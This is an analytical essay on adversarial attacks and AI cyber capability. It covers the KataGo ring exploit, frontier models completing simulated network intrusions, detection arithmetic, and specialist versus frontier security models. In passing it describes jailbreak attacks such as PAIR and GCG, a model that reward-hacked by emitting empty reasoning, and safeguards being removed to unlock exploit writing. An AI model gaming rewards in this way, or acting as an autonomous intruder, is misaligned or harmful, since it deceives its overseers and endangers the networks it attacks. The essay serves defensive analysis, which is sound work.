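The nine rounds also weakened the program in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the hardened program lost 66% of its games to the undefended version of KataGo it had started from. So developers may have to choose between programs A and B, even in a game where nothing in principle stops a player from being good at both ordinary play and resisting attacks.

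### How far the result carries over

The Go experiments are strong evidence that a specialist can be superhuman on average and still lose to an attack that takes relatively little compute to develop. They are much weaker evidence that a general attacker can beat a specialist, because the winning adversary was extremely narrow. Its network had about a million parameters, compared with 47 million for the version of KataGo it beat, and it had learned only how to exploit KataGo. When Wang and colleagues tested it without further training against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games respectively.

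Pelrine's wins are the best hint that breadth matters. He understood the idea behind the ring and used it against programs he had not trained on, including Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. But Pelrine is also a Go expert, and he learned the attack from a narrow program that had found it first. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of its many users had discovered the ring.

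Many real attackers also can't practise the way the adversary did. It needed a million games against an opponent that never changed, and it could query KataGo's network between moves. A company can limit how often outsiders, such as criminals probing a payment filter, may try its detector. These limits protect much less if the attacker can practise on something similar. Pelrine learned from games against one copy of KataGo and then beat a stranger's copy.

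A real defender can also retrain after an attack, and the compute figures from Go look surprisingly favourable to the defence. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 GPU-days training KataGo and 5,114 training its adversaries, about 18 times as much. If every new attack takes that much more compute than the repair, a bank that can absorb some losses from each attack may well win in the long run. But a laboratory that must prevent every release of a pathogen can't rely on repairs afterwards. The defender also has to notice the attack, and while a lost game of Go is obvious, an intruder in a network may go undetected for months.

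Later work suggests that retraining can also help a lot outside Go, though some attacks still succeed. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a language model trained in a game against an attacking model that writes prompts to elicit harmful answers. The success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the target, fell from 45% to 7%, and that of GCG, another automated attack, fell from 62% to 25%. Finding attacks with less computing power would make this kind of training more thorough, since the search for attacks took most of the computing power in the Go experiments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one possible way to do this, a method called MADRID that finds situations where game-playing systems fail and doesn't require training an adversary, though attackers could use it too.

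Few organisations rely on a single model. The rule against premature passing was a crude extra layer of defence. It stopped the passing attack completely, but made KataGo lose stones in some positions where passing was the right move. Simple restrictions have worked well elsewhere. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences for AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, rewriting the instructions until they get past the defence. The defences that held up best restricted where an agent could get the inputs for its actions, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

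A second layer of defence helps most if it fails on different cases from the first. A much weaker amateur watching KataGo's games could have prevented nearly all of these losses. A second Go program might not have, because at least six leading programs are vulnerable to the ring attack, and so was the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built to be different. A bank that backs up its fraud model with another trained on the same payments could have the same problem.

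## What does general ability give an attacker inside one domain?

Cyber security offers better evidence than Go of how much general ability helps an attacker, because researchers routinely test general language models as cyber attackers. A general model might apply skills from ordinary programming, stay on task through a long attack, adapt to what it finds, choose a weakly defended entry point, or use specialist tools well. Most of the tests measure these abilities without anyone trying to stop the attack.

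### Skill carried over from programming

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved unusually good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, the model's general abilities transferred to attacking software.

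Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got beyond the second level once, while Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

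The team ran Mythos Preview in the same simple harness as in earlier work, with a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Elaborate software around the model therefore does not explain its success at finding previously unknown flaws.

This is still weaker evidence of transfer than a controlled experiment would give. General training data include a lot of writing about security, so some of the skill may come from that writing rather than from transfer. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the non-security material, much as Hernandez and colleagues did for Python.

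Some support comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and also considers it a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also tracks the length of security task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate, as of February 2026, that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks in general, figures from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The similar rates are consistent with a common cause but don't prove one.

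The gains are also uneven. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said that Mythos Preview found one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code. R&D World reported that earlier AI tools had found more, though those tools may have left little to find. Anthropic later reported that a newer model, Mythos 5, scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tasks.

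Transfer also helps defenders. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws, and Anthropic gave selected defenders early access for that reason.

### Long chains of steps

Finding one flaw is rarely enough to take over a network. An intruder usually has to get into one machine, find passwords or other credentials there, use them to reach a second machine, and continue until it controls something valuable. *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test by the security company Irregular, notes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order or to recover from their own errors.

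To measure this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's industrial-control range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's office network.

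Neither range had active defenders or defensive software. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

General reliability matters so much here because the chance of failure compounds with each step. If each of 32 steps succeeds independently with probability $r$, the whole attack succeeds with probability $r^{32}$, which is about 30% when $r$ is 96.3% and about 60% when $r$ is 98.4%. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes, or recovers from slightly more of them, can therefore finish twice as many attacks.

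Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump between two of OpenAI's general models. On CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

Slightly older models had more trouble with long attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on eight company-like networks containing 156 machines. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks that follow a first break-in, and none of the others completed much more than 15%. In one typical failure, agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it properly for the credentials that would have let them into the next system.

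### Adjusting to an unfamiliar network

A fixed attack script works only under conditions its author foresaw, whereas a general model can try something else when those conditions don't hold. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a service with a standard exploitation tool. In another, it wrote its own exploit for the same service and got in. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious code, the agent could write a variant that the software missed.

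The 32-step range is a limited test of this ability because AISI had planted a route through it. AISI later built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control in every run they completed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

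The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168. At that price, an attacker could afford to try attacking many companies.

Some features of the test favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse and, for technical reasons, turned off one of Windows's protections. Automated security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no login credentials. The perfect score therefore applies to an attacker who is already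 partly inside the network. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests the same ability on real products. Each task gives a model current software or hardware and a goal that the testers can verify, with no planted flaw or known route to the goal. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

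| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty classes are rough guides, since both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. GPT-6 Astra also had some help. For example, when it broke into a browser, the testers had switched off the sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

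OpenAI rates the model's security ability as "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as a suitably equipped model being able to find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage. The empty Elite row suggests that some targets are still beyond it, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A defender who can harden its systems that much may still be fairly safe, but few organisations protect all their systems so well.

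### Entry points, timing and tools

An attacker can go around a strong defence. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks while AI agents defended them. In a network of six machines, a defender guarded one of two web servers, so the attacker went in through the other and captured 4 of 6 targets, compared with all 6 when there was no defence. In a larger network with ten similar web servers, guarding one of them reduced the attacker's captures only from 20 of 30 targets to 18.

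Breadth explains little of this success, because a narrow attack program could also have tried the other server. General judgement should matter more in deciding which of many machines are worth the time. Liu and colleagues found that their agents did this poorly, spending many steps on machines with no usable weakness.

Attackers can also choose when to strike. After a software maker publishes a patch, many organisations take time to install it, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into exploits. Arriving after another attacker can also help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy institute RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by continuing from where a different model had broken into a system. We can learn little about the value of timing from simulated networks, because the researchers decide when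 each run begins.

General attackers can also use specialist tools. Liu and colleagues gave all their agents the same set of standard security tools. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used one that searches websites for hidden pages, and it also found the most flaws in web applications. The researchers then tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for authorised attacks that test a company's defences, on cases that no general agent had solved. It also failed, and it did not search for credentials that would have let it get further. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but the specialised harness did not make up for the missing judgement.

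### The arithmetic of detection

A long attack gives the defender many chances to notice it. If the defender catches each of $k$ steps independently with probability $d$, the intrusion passes unseen with probability

$$(1-d)^k.$$

If each step of a 32-step intrusion has a 5% chance of being detected, about 19% of intrusions go undetected, compared with about 72% if the chance is 1%. Suppose a model would complete 60% of its attacks if nobody opposed it, and that any detection stops an attack. Its chance of success per attempt, $p$, would then be about 12% at the 5% detection rate and 43% at the 1% rate.

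Real steps are not independent. An intruder who steals an administrator's account can make all its later actions look like the administrator's work. If a company keeps no logs from one part of its network, it will miss every step taken there. If half of all intrusions are invisible to the company's monitoring, and it catches each step of the other half with probability 10%, the average is still 5% a step, but about 52% of intrusions pass unseen instead of 19%. For a given average, differences in how easily intrusions are detected always help attackers, and an attacker who can find the invisible routes will use them every time.

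Differences in the chance of detection between the steps of a single intrusion help the defender. Suppose every intruder must pass two checkpoints, each of which independently catches 80% of intruders, and the other 30 steps are unwatched. The average is again 5% a step, yet only 4% of intrusions pass unseen. This is a good argument for dividing a network into separate parts and closely watching the crossings between them. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, recommends such divisions because they also stop a flaw in one component from giving access to the others.

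An alert stops an intrusion only if someone acts on it in time. If overworked staff follow up one alert in five, a 5% per-step chance of detection becomes an effective 1%, and about 72% of intrusions avoid any response. Slow responses also help the attacker. If a response takes as long as the attacker needs for 16 steps, only alerts during the first 16 can stop the attack from finishing, and 44% of intrusions set off none in that period.

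The time defenders have to react varies enormously. GPT-6.2 Astra's 15-hour attacks on Zero Energy would give even a slow security team enough time, but the security company Palo Alto Networks has reported cases in which an intruder stole data just 39 seconds after first gaining access. An attacker who wants one exposed file may also need far fewer than 32 steps. If each step has a 5% chance of being detected, a three-step attack goes unnoticed 86% of the time.

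Current agents may be fairly easy to detect. Liu and colleagues' agents repeatedly set off decoy systems and left warnings in the logs. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading defences, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved at nearly everything else. That comparison rests on few tasks, since there are only 22 across all the skills tested. The AISI ranges add little on this point, because agents there are not penalised for triggering alerts and so have no reason to avoid them. Haigh said that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

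### Tests against live defenders

Experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare attacks on the same networks with and without an active defence. The defending agents could watch for intrusions, block connections, stop programs and change passwords. They had administrator access and knew the network's layout, which the attacker had to discover.

The attacker captured nothing in an hour on either the six-machine or the 30-machine network, whether one defending agent controlled every machine or each machine had its own. Running a single Opus 4.6 defender for all 30 machines cost \$1.31. However, on the larger network the defenders won by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The score counted only what the attacker captured, so the outage did not lower the defence's score. At a real company, customers would also have lost access, and a defence that requires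 this may fail the cost condition for outmatching an attacker.

The researchers then used two more realistic ranges, built for professional and military exercises, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. In a company network, Opus 4.6 as defender reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attack to about a third of its former speed. The attacker was also Opus 4.6, which is much weaker at this work than Mythos Preview, so these results may not hold against newer models, though stronger models could also improve the defence.

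On the same company network, a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker but did not respond adequately. It noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had and removed some malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of systems it was supposed to protect. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as when there was no defender.

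*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence that tries to combine speed with judgement. One part makes simple responses within a fixed time, while a slower reasoning model tracks events across successive alerts and handles attacks that the quick responses cannot contain.

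## Do purpose-trained security models beat general frontier models?

Cisco, IBM and the company Dream have each trained small language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for security work. If specialised training gives these models deep security expertise, they should outperform general models many times their size on security tasks. So far they have done so mainly on one kind of task, sorting known flaws into types.

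### How a small security model is made

Developers start from an open general model and usually train it in three stages. First, they continue pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, using mostly security text such as vulnerability records and attack reports. Second, they fine-tune it on instruction examples, which pair a question or task with a good answer. Third, they use either reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards correct answers, or preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the better one.

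Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning went through all three stages. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of security text. Cisco then trained it on about two million examples with written-out reasoning, which Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash helped generate. Only a little over a quarter of these examples concerned security, and about a third were mathematics and programming. In the reinforcement stage, the model answered each question five times and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Because the program checked only the final answer, the model began to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No", and the researchers had to add a penalty for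 this.

Dream put most of its effort into the text for further pretraining. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) collected vulnerability records, catalogues of attack techniques, detection rules and official guidance. They then had a small general model rewrite this material as paraphrases, textbook chapters, short questions with answers, and explanations of severity scores. Training on the rewritten text produced better scores on nearly every test than training on about twice as much raw security text. The 8-billion-parameter MiST took only 57 GPU-hours to train, and the 32-billion version took 341. Almost all the improvement came before the final preference stage, which used general examples.

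IBM built CyberPal 2.0, a family of models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, without further pretraining (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*). The team started with about 400,000 instruction examples covering 105 kinds of task. Experts set out the reasoning steps for each kind of task, and a larger general model rewrote the answers to follow those steps, using web searches to check and fill them in. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on the original examples raised the average score on nine tests from 65.2% to 68.6%, and training on the rewritten ones raised it to 72.7%.

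All three companies therefore used general models to write much of the training data for their specialist models. The resulting small models are still much better, at least on a test of matching descriptions of known vulnerabilities to weakness types from a standard list. The figures below are each developer's own.

| Specialist | General model of the same size | General model's score | Specialist's score |
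|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1% | 75.3% |
| MiST-8B | Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 73.9% |
| MiST-32B | Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| CyberPal 2.0-8B | Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| CyberPal 2.0-20B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.0% | 87.4% |

### Comparisons with frontier models

CyberPal's largest model came first on this matching test, ahead of Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI software for finding flaws, presents the result in its marketing as a small model beating frontier models (*How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*). But the three OpenAI models date from 2024 and January 2025, and frontier models have improved a lot since.

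Yang and colleagues ran a newer comparison that includes GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching vulnerabilities to weakness types | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| The same task with recent vulnerabilities | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber threats | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| Questions that need several linked facts | 41.1% | 64.3% |
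| Extracting attack techniques from descriptions | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 72.5% | 88.8% |

A 2.5-point lead is small on a test of 1,000 questions. It nearly disappears on the second test, whose 3,000 entries from 2024 and 2025 are less likely to have appeared in training data. GPT-5 leads by about 9 to 23 points on the other tests. On SecBench, the specialist scored slightly lower than the ordinary Llama model of the same size, which got 74.9%.

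Matching flaws to weakness types probably suits a specialist because much of it depends on knowing how the maintainers of public databases apply their labels. Some types, such as "missing authorization" and "incorrect authorization", are so similar that a general model can understand a flaw and still pick the wrong one. More general ability hardly helps, as GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 all scored between 72% and 73% despite differing a lot on other tests. Correct labels help a defender sort reports and decide what to patch first, but an attacker can exploit a flaw without knowing its official type.

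Ovadia and colleagues compared MiST with a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, though this is a small version and they switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over 13 security tests, MiST-8B scored 61.7%, MiST-32B 63.2% and GPT-5.4-mini 61.2%. They also retested CyberPal's 20-billion-parameter model, which scored 73% on the matching test, compared with the 87% IBM reported. Switching off reasoning may have lowered the score, because IBM had trained the model to reason in steps. IBM's test conditions also seem to have been easier, since the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 63% there and only about 54% in Cisco's and Dream's tests. IBM's 87% therefore can't be compared with Cisco's 73% for GPT-5. None of the three comparisons includes a flagship model from 2026, so it is unclear whether the specialists still lead even at matching.

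### From labels to real code and real incidents

The PrimeVul test is closer to the task of finding flaws. It contains pairs of real C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The highest score in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison was 18%, which an 8-billion-parameter MiST reached, while GPT-5.4-mini scored about 10%.

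Models can do worse than random guessing because the two functions in each pair are nearly identical, and a model that gives both the same verdict always fails the pair. They seem to flag risky-looking code without determining whether the patch removed the risk. MiST improved more than its Qwen baseline when the researchers fine-tuned both on PrimeVul's training examples, so security training gave it a better starting point. GPT-5.4-mini scored low with its reasoning off, but that is weak evidence about a much stronger model such as Mythos Preview.

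The evidence on investigating incidents is thinner still. Ovadia and colleagues did not test MiST on logs, on sorting live alerts or on long tasks with tools, and they warn against treating its scores as proof that it is ready for live operations. Levi and colleagues tested CyberPal on two applied tasks. In the first, it had to identify the technique used in an attack from a report of the attack. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 79.5%, against 76.8% for its baseline, and the 4-billion version scored 82.8%, against 74%. In the second, it had to adjust a vulnerability's severity score to a particular product, and it again did better than the baselines. But both tasks supply the relevant material, whereas an investigator has to decide what to look for next. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, the small defender alias2-mini detected the intruder but responded badly.

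### The case for security-specific foundation models

Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* that security needs its own foundation models. They report that frontier models found only 4–8% of the flaws in a set of web applications, while agents that followed a professional tester's methodology detected over 50% "per family" of vulnerability. All of them work for SuperIntel, which built two of the models they tested. They cite BloombergGPT as a precedent for specialisation, although it performed poorly against GPT-4.

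Their main experiment used five applications with 118 known flaws. The main results come from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, in four set-ups:

| Set-up | Flaws found | Share of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 17 | 14% |
| Security tools added | 36 | 31% |
| Tools and a tester's methodology | 83 | 70% |
| Methodology built into a fixed program that confirms each flaw | 68 | 58% |

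Claude Code's totals across the five applications, 14% of the flaws with a simple prompt and 31% with tools, are higher than the paper's headline ranges of 4–8% and 10–19%. Those ranges may be based on only two of the applications, an online marketplace and a project manager. Of the 53 flaws in those two, Claude Code found 4 (8%) with a simple prompt and 10 (19%) with tools.

The headline also compares two different measures. Coverage is the same as recall, but detection per family can leave out the families in which a system finds nothing. In the marketplace application, for example, the fixed program found all 18 flaws in the five families that the paper's breakdown lists, but the application had 32 flaws, so coverage was 56%. Measured by coverage alone, the methodology still raised the total found from 36 flaws to 83 with the same tools.

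That gain came from the specialised harness, because both tests used Claude Code. Without the harness, Claude Code tested pages haphazardly and lost track of which user it had logged in as. The harness gave each type of flaw its own agent and procedure. For instance, to check whether one customer could read another's orders, an agent kept two accounts open and compared what each could see.

The model still mattered. In the same harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 flaws and raised 45 false alarms, and on longer runs it drifted back to testing at random. GPT-5.4 dropped out because it kept refusing the work, but refusals can't explain the improvement in Claude Code. Dahiya and colleagues say only that SuperIntel's own attack model found a similar number of flaws to Claude Code inside the fixed program. That is doubtful evidence for specialised training, since they generated some of the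 training data from the same five applications.

A second experiment does test a specialised model directly. SuperIntel made its defence model by further training an open model with 80 billion parameters. The model judged 150 functions, 78 of which had flaws. It found 66 of the flaws and wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 harmless functions. Codex 5.3, OpenAI's general model for programming, found 64 and wrongly flagged 11. The specialised model did better on both counts, but differences of two and four functions could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found 71 flaws but wrongly flagged 26 harmless functions, so part of the difference between models is how readily they flag a function. SuperIntel had trained its model to answer "harmless" when in doubt.

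Flaws are also much rarer in real programs than in this test set. If one function in 100 were flawed and the measured rates held, precision would be about 8% for SuperIntel's model and 5% for Codex 5.3. With either model, engineers would spend most of their time on false alarms unless something else checked the reports first.

### Can small models find what Mythos Preview found?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE published a reply by its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that small, cheap open models "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. According to Clubic's *Mythos démystifié*, another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.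 Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model and the expertise built into that system. Clubic notes that this conclusion suits AISLE, which sells such a system.

AISLE gave the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior", so they did not have to search for the flaws. A passage quoted in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a discussion evelinag (2026) started on a programmers' forum, shows this. One participant there defended the method by arguing that a good harness would produce such hints by itself. That is possible, but Carlini and colleagues had given Mythos Preview only a simple harness and a general request to find a flaw.

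False alarms are another problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models flagged 18 of 18 flawed cases but also 12 of 18 harmless ones. At that rate, a model searching 1,000 functions, only one of them flawed, would raise about 666 false alarms. A fairer test would leave the model to search without help. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) does this with nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, using the code from before the repairs. Several models could identify all nine when told where to look and what to look for, so the benchmark scores only whether models find the flaws without those hints.

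AISLE's experiment is also weak evidence for purpose-trained models because its small models were general ones, such as versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. It is evidence about how much a specialised harness can add to a cheap model. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a similar result from the code-scanning company Semgrep, which tested how well models find places where an application lets one user open another's data. Semgrep scored the results by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. GLM-5.2, a general open model, scored 39% with a plain prompt, and the best Claude model scored 37% in Claude Code. Semgrep's Drew Dennison said that adding a decent harness changed scores more than switching models did. He also said that Mythos Preview's real strength was building working exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

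The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that, in AISI's measurements, the best open models trailed closed ones by about four months on separate security tasks and seven on simulated networks. A company that builds its security model from an open model therefore starts several months behind an attacker with the best closed model, and its security training has to close that gap.

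AISLE's best evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked program. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg, its maintainer, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security had returned an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE's system then produced 29 reports, six of which became officially recorded vulnerabilities. The system had to find these flaws itself, in code that two frontier developers' tools had just searched. But this is only one program, and AISLE chose to publicise the result. On FreeBSD, by Fort's own count in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE and Anthropic each had three recorded vulnerabilities in the same release cycle. To measure what the model contributes, somebody would have to run AISLE's system on the same code twice, once with a small model and once with Mythos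 Preview.

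## What is gained by building the specialist from a frontier model?

OpenAI builds its security models from its strongest general models. This can help a defender in three ways. Further training on security tasks can make the model better at them. It can also make the model refuse fewer requests from people doing legitimate security work. A harness can divide a large job among many copies of the model and check what they report. Published scores often reflect both the model's skill and how rarely it refuses, so a defender has to separate the two before judging what specialisation has added.

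### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Cyber line began with GPT-5.4-Cyber. TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes it as a variant of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could also reverse-engineer software (work out what a program does without its source code). OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026 and released the full version on 22 June. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the preview mainly reduced refusals and the full version added skill. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, the full version scored 85.6% and ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's general model, so the specialist led both general models by less than four points.

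GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws and build exploit chains. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November.

Approved customers use these models through the Daybreak programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers the Cyber models, for developing exploits and testing systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

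Google has relied more on the data and software around its models. In 2025 it introduced Sec-Gemini v1, which combined a Gemini model with the company's threat intelligence, and CodeMender, an agent that used Gemini models to write and check security patches. The scores below cover only one of Google's general models, so they can't show how its approach compares with OpenAI's.

### Separating skill from permission

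In most tests a refusal counts as a failure. If a model attempts a share $a$ of the tasks and succeeds at a share $c$ of those it attempts, its score is

$$S = a \times c.$$

Training can raise the score by making the model more willing (a higher $a$) or more able (a higher $c$).

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much permission to write exploits can change a model's results. The test contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the flaws with OpenAI's safety filters off and none with the default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the default filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

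Models still refuse some tasks with the filters switched off, because developers also train them to refuse. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks. Models can also give up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, and often abandoned flaws early as unusable. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 12 and also often abandoned flaws early.

OpenAI measured permission directly with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check or developing a chain of exploits.

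| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue hardly changes the result because it removes the filters around the model but not the refusals trained into it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief would certainly need such a tool, but an authorised tester might too.

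Fewer refusals give the defender no advantage over an attacker whose model already rarely refuses. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. For those attackers, $a$ is close to 1. A Cyber model removes the handicap that refusals create for the defender.

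### The November scores

All the figures in this table are OpenAI's own. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives most of them. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports Astra's ExploitGym score from its September launch.

| Test | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 32.1% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
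| Flaws found in web applications, without source code (recall) | not given | 32% | 40.3% |
| RemoteExploitBench | not given | refused every task | 95% |

The most dramatic result, on RemoteExploitBench, is the least informative about skill. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra attempted none of the tasks, so its $a$ was zero and the result doesn't show how many exploits it could have written. The benchmark also seems small, since GPT-6 Cyber scored 95% while failing only one task, which implies about 20 tasks.

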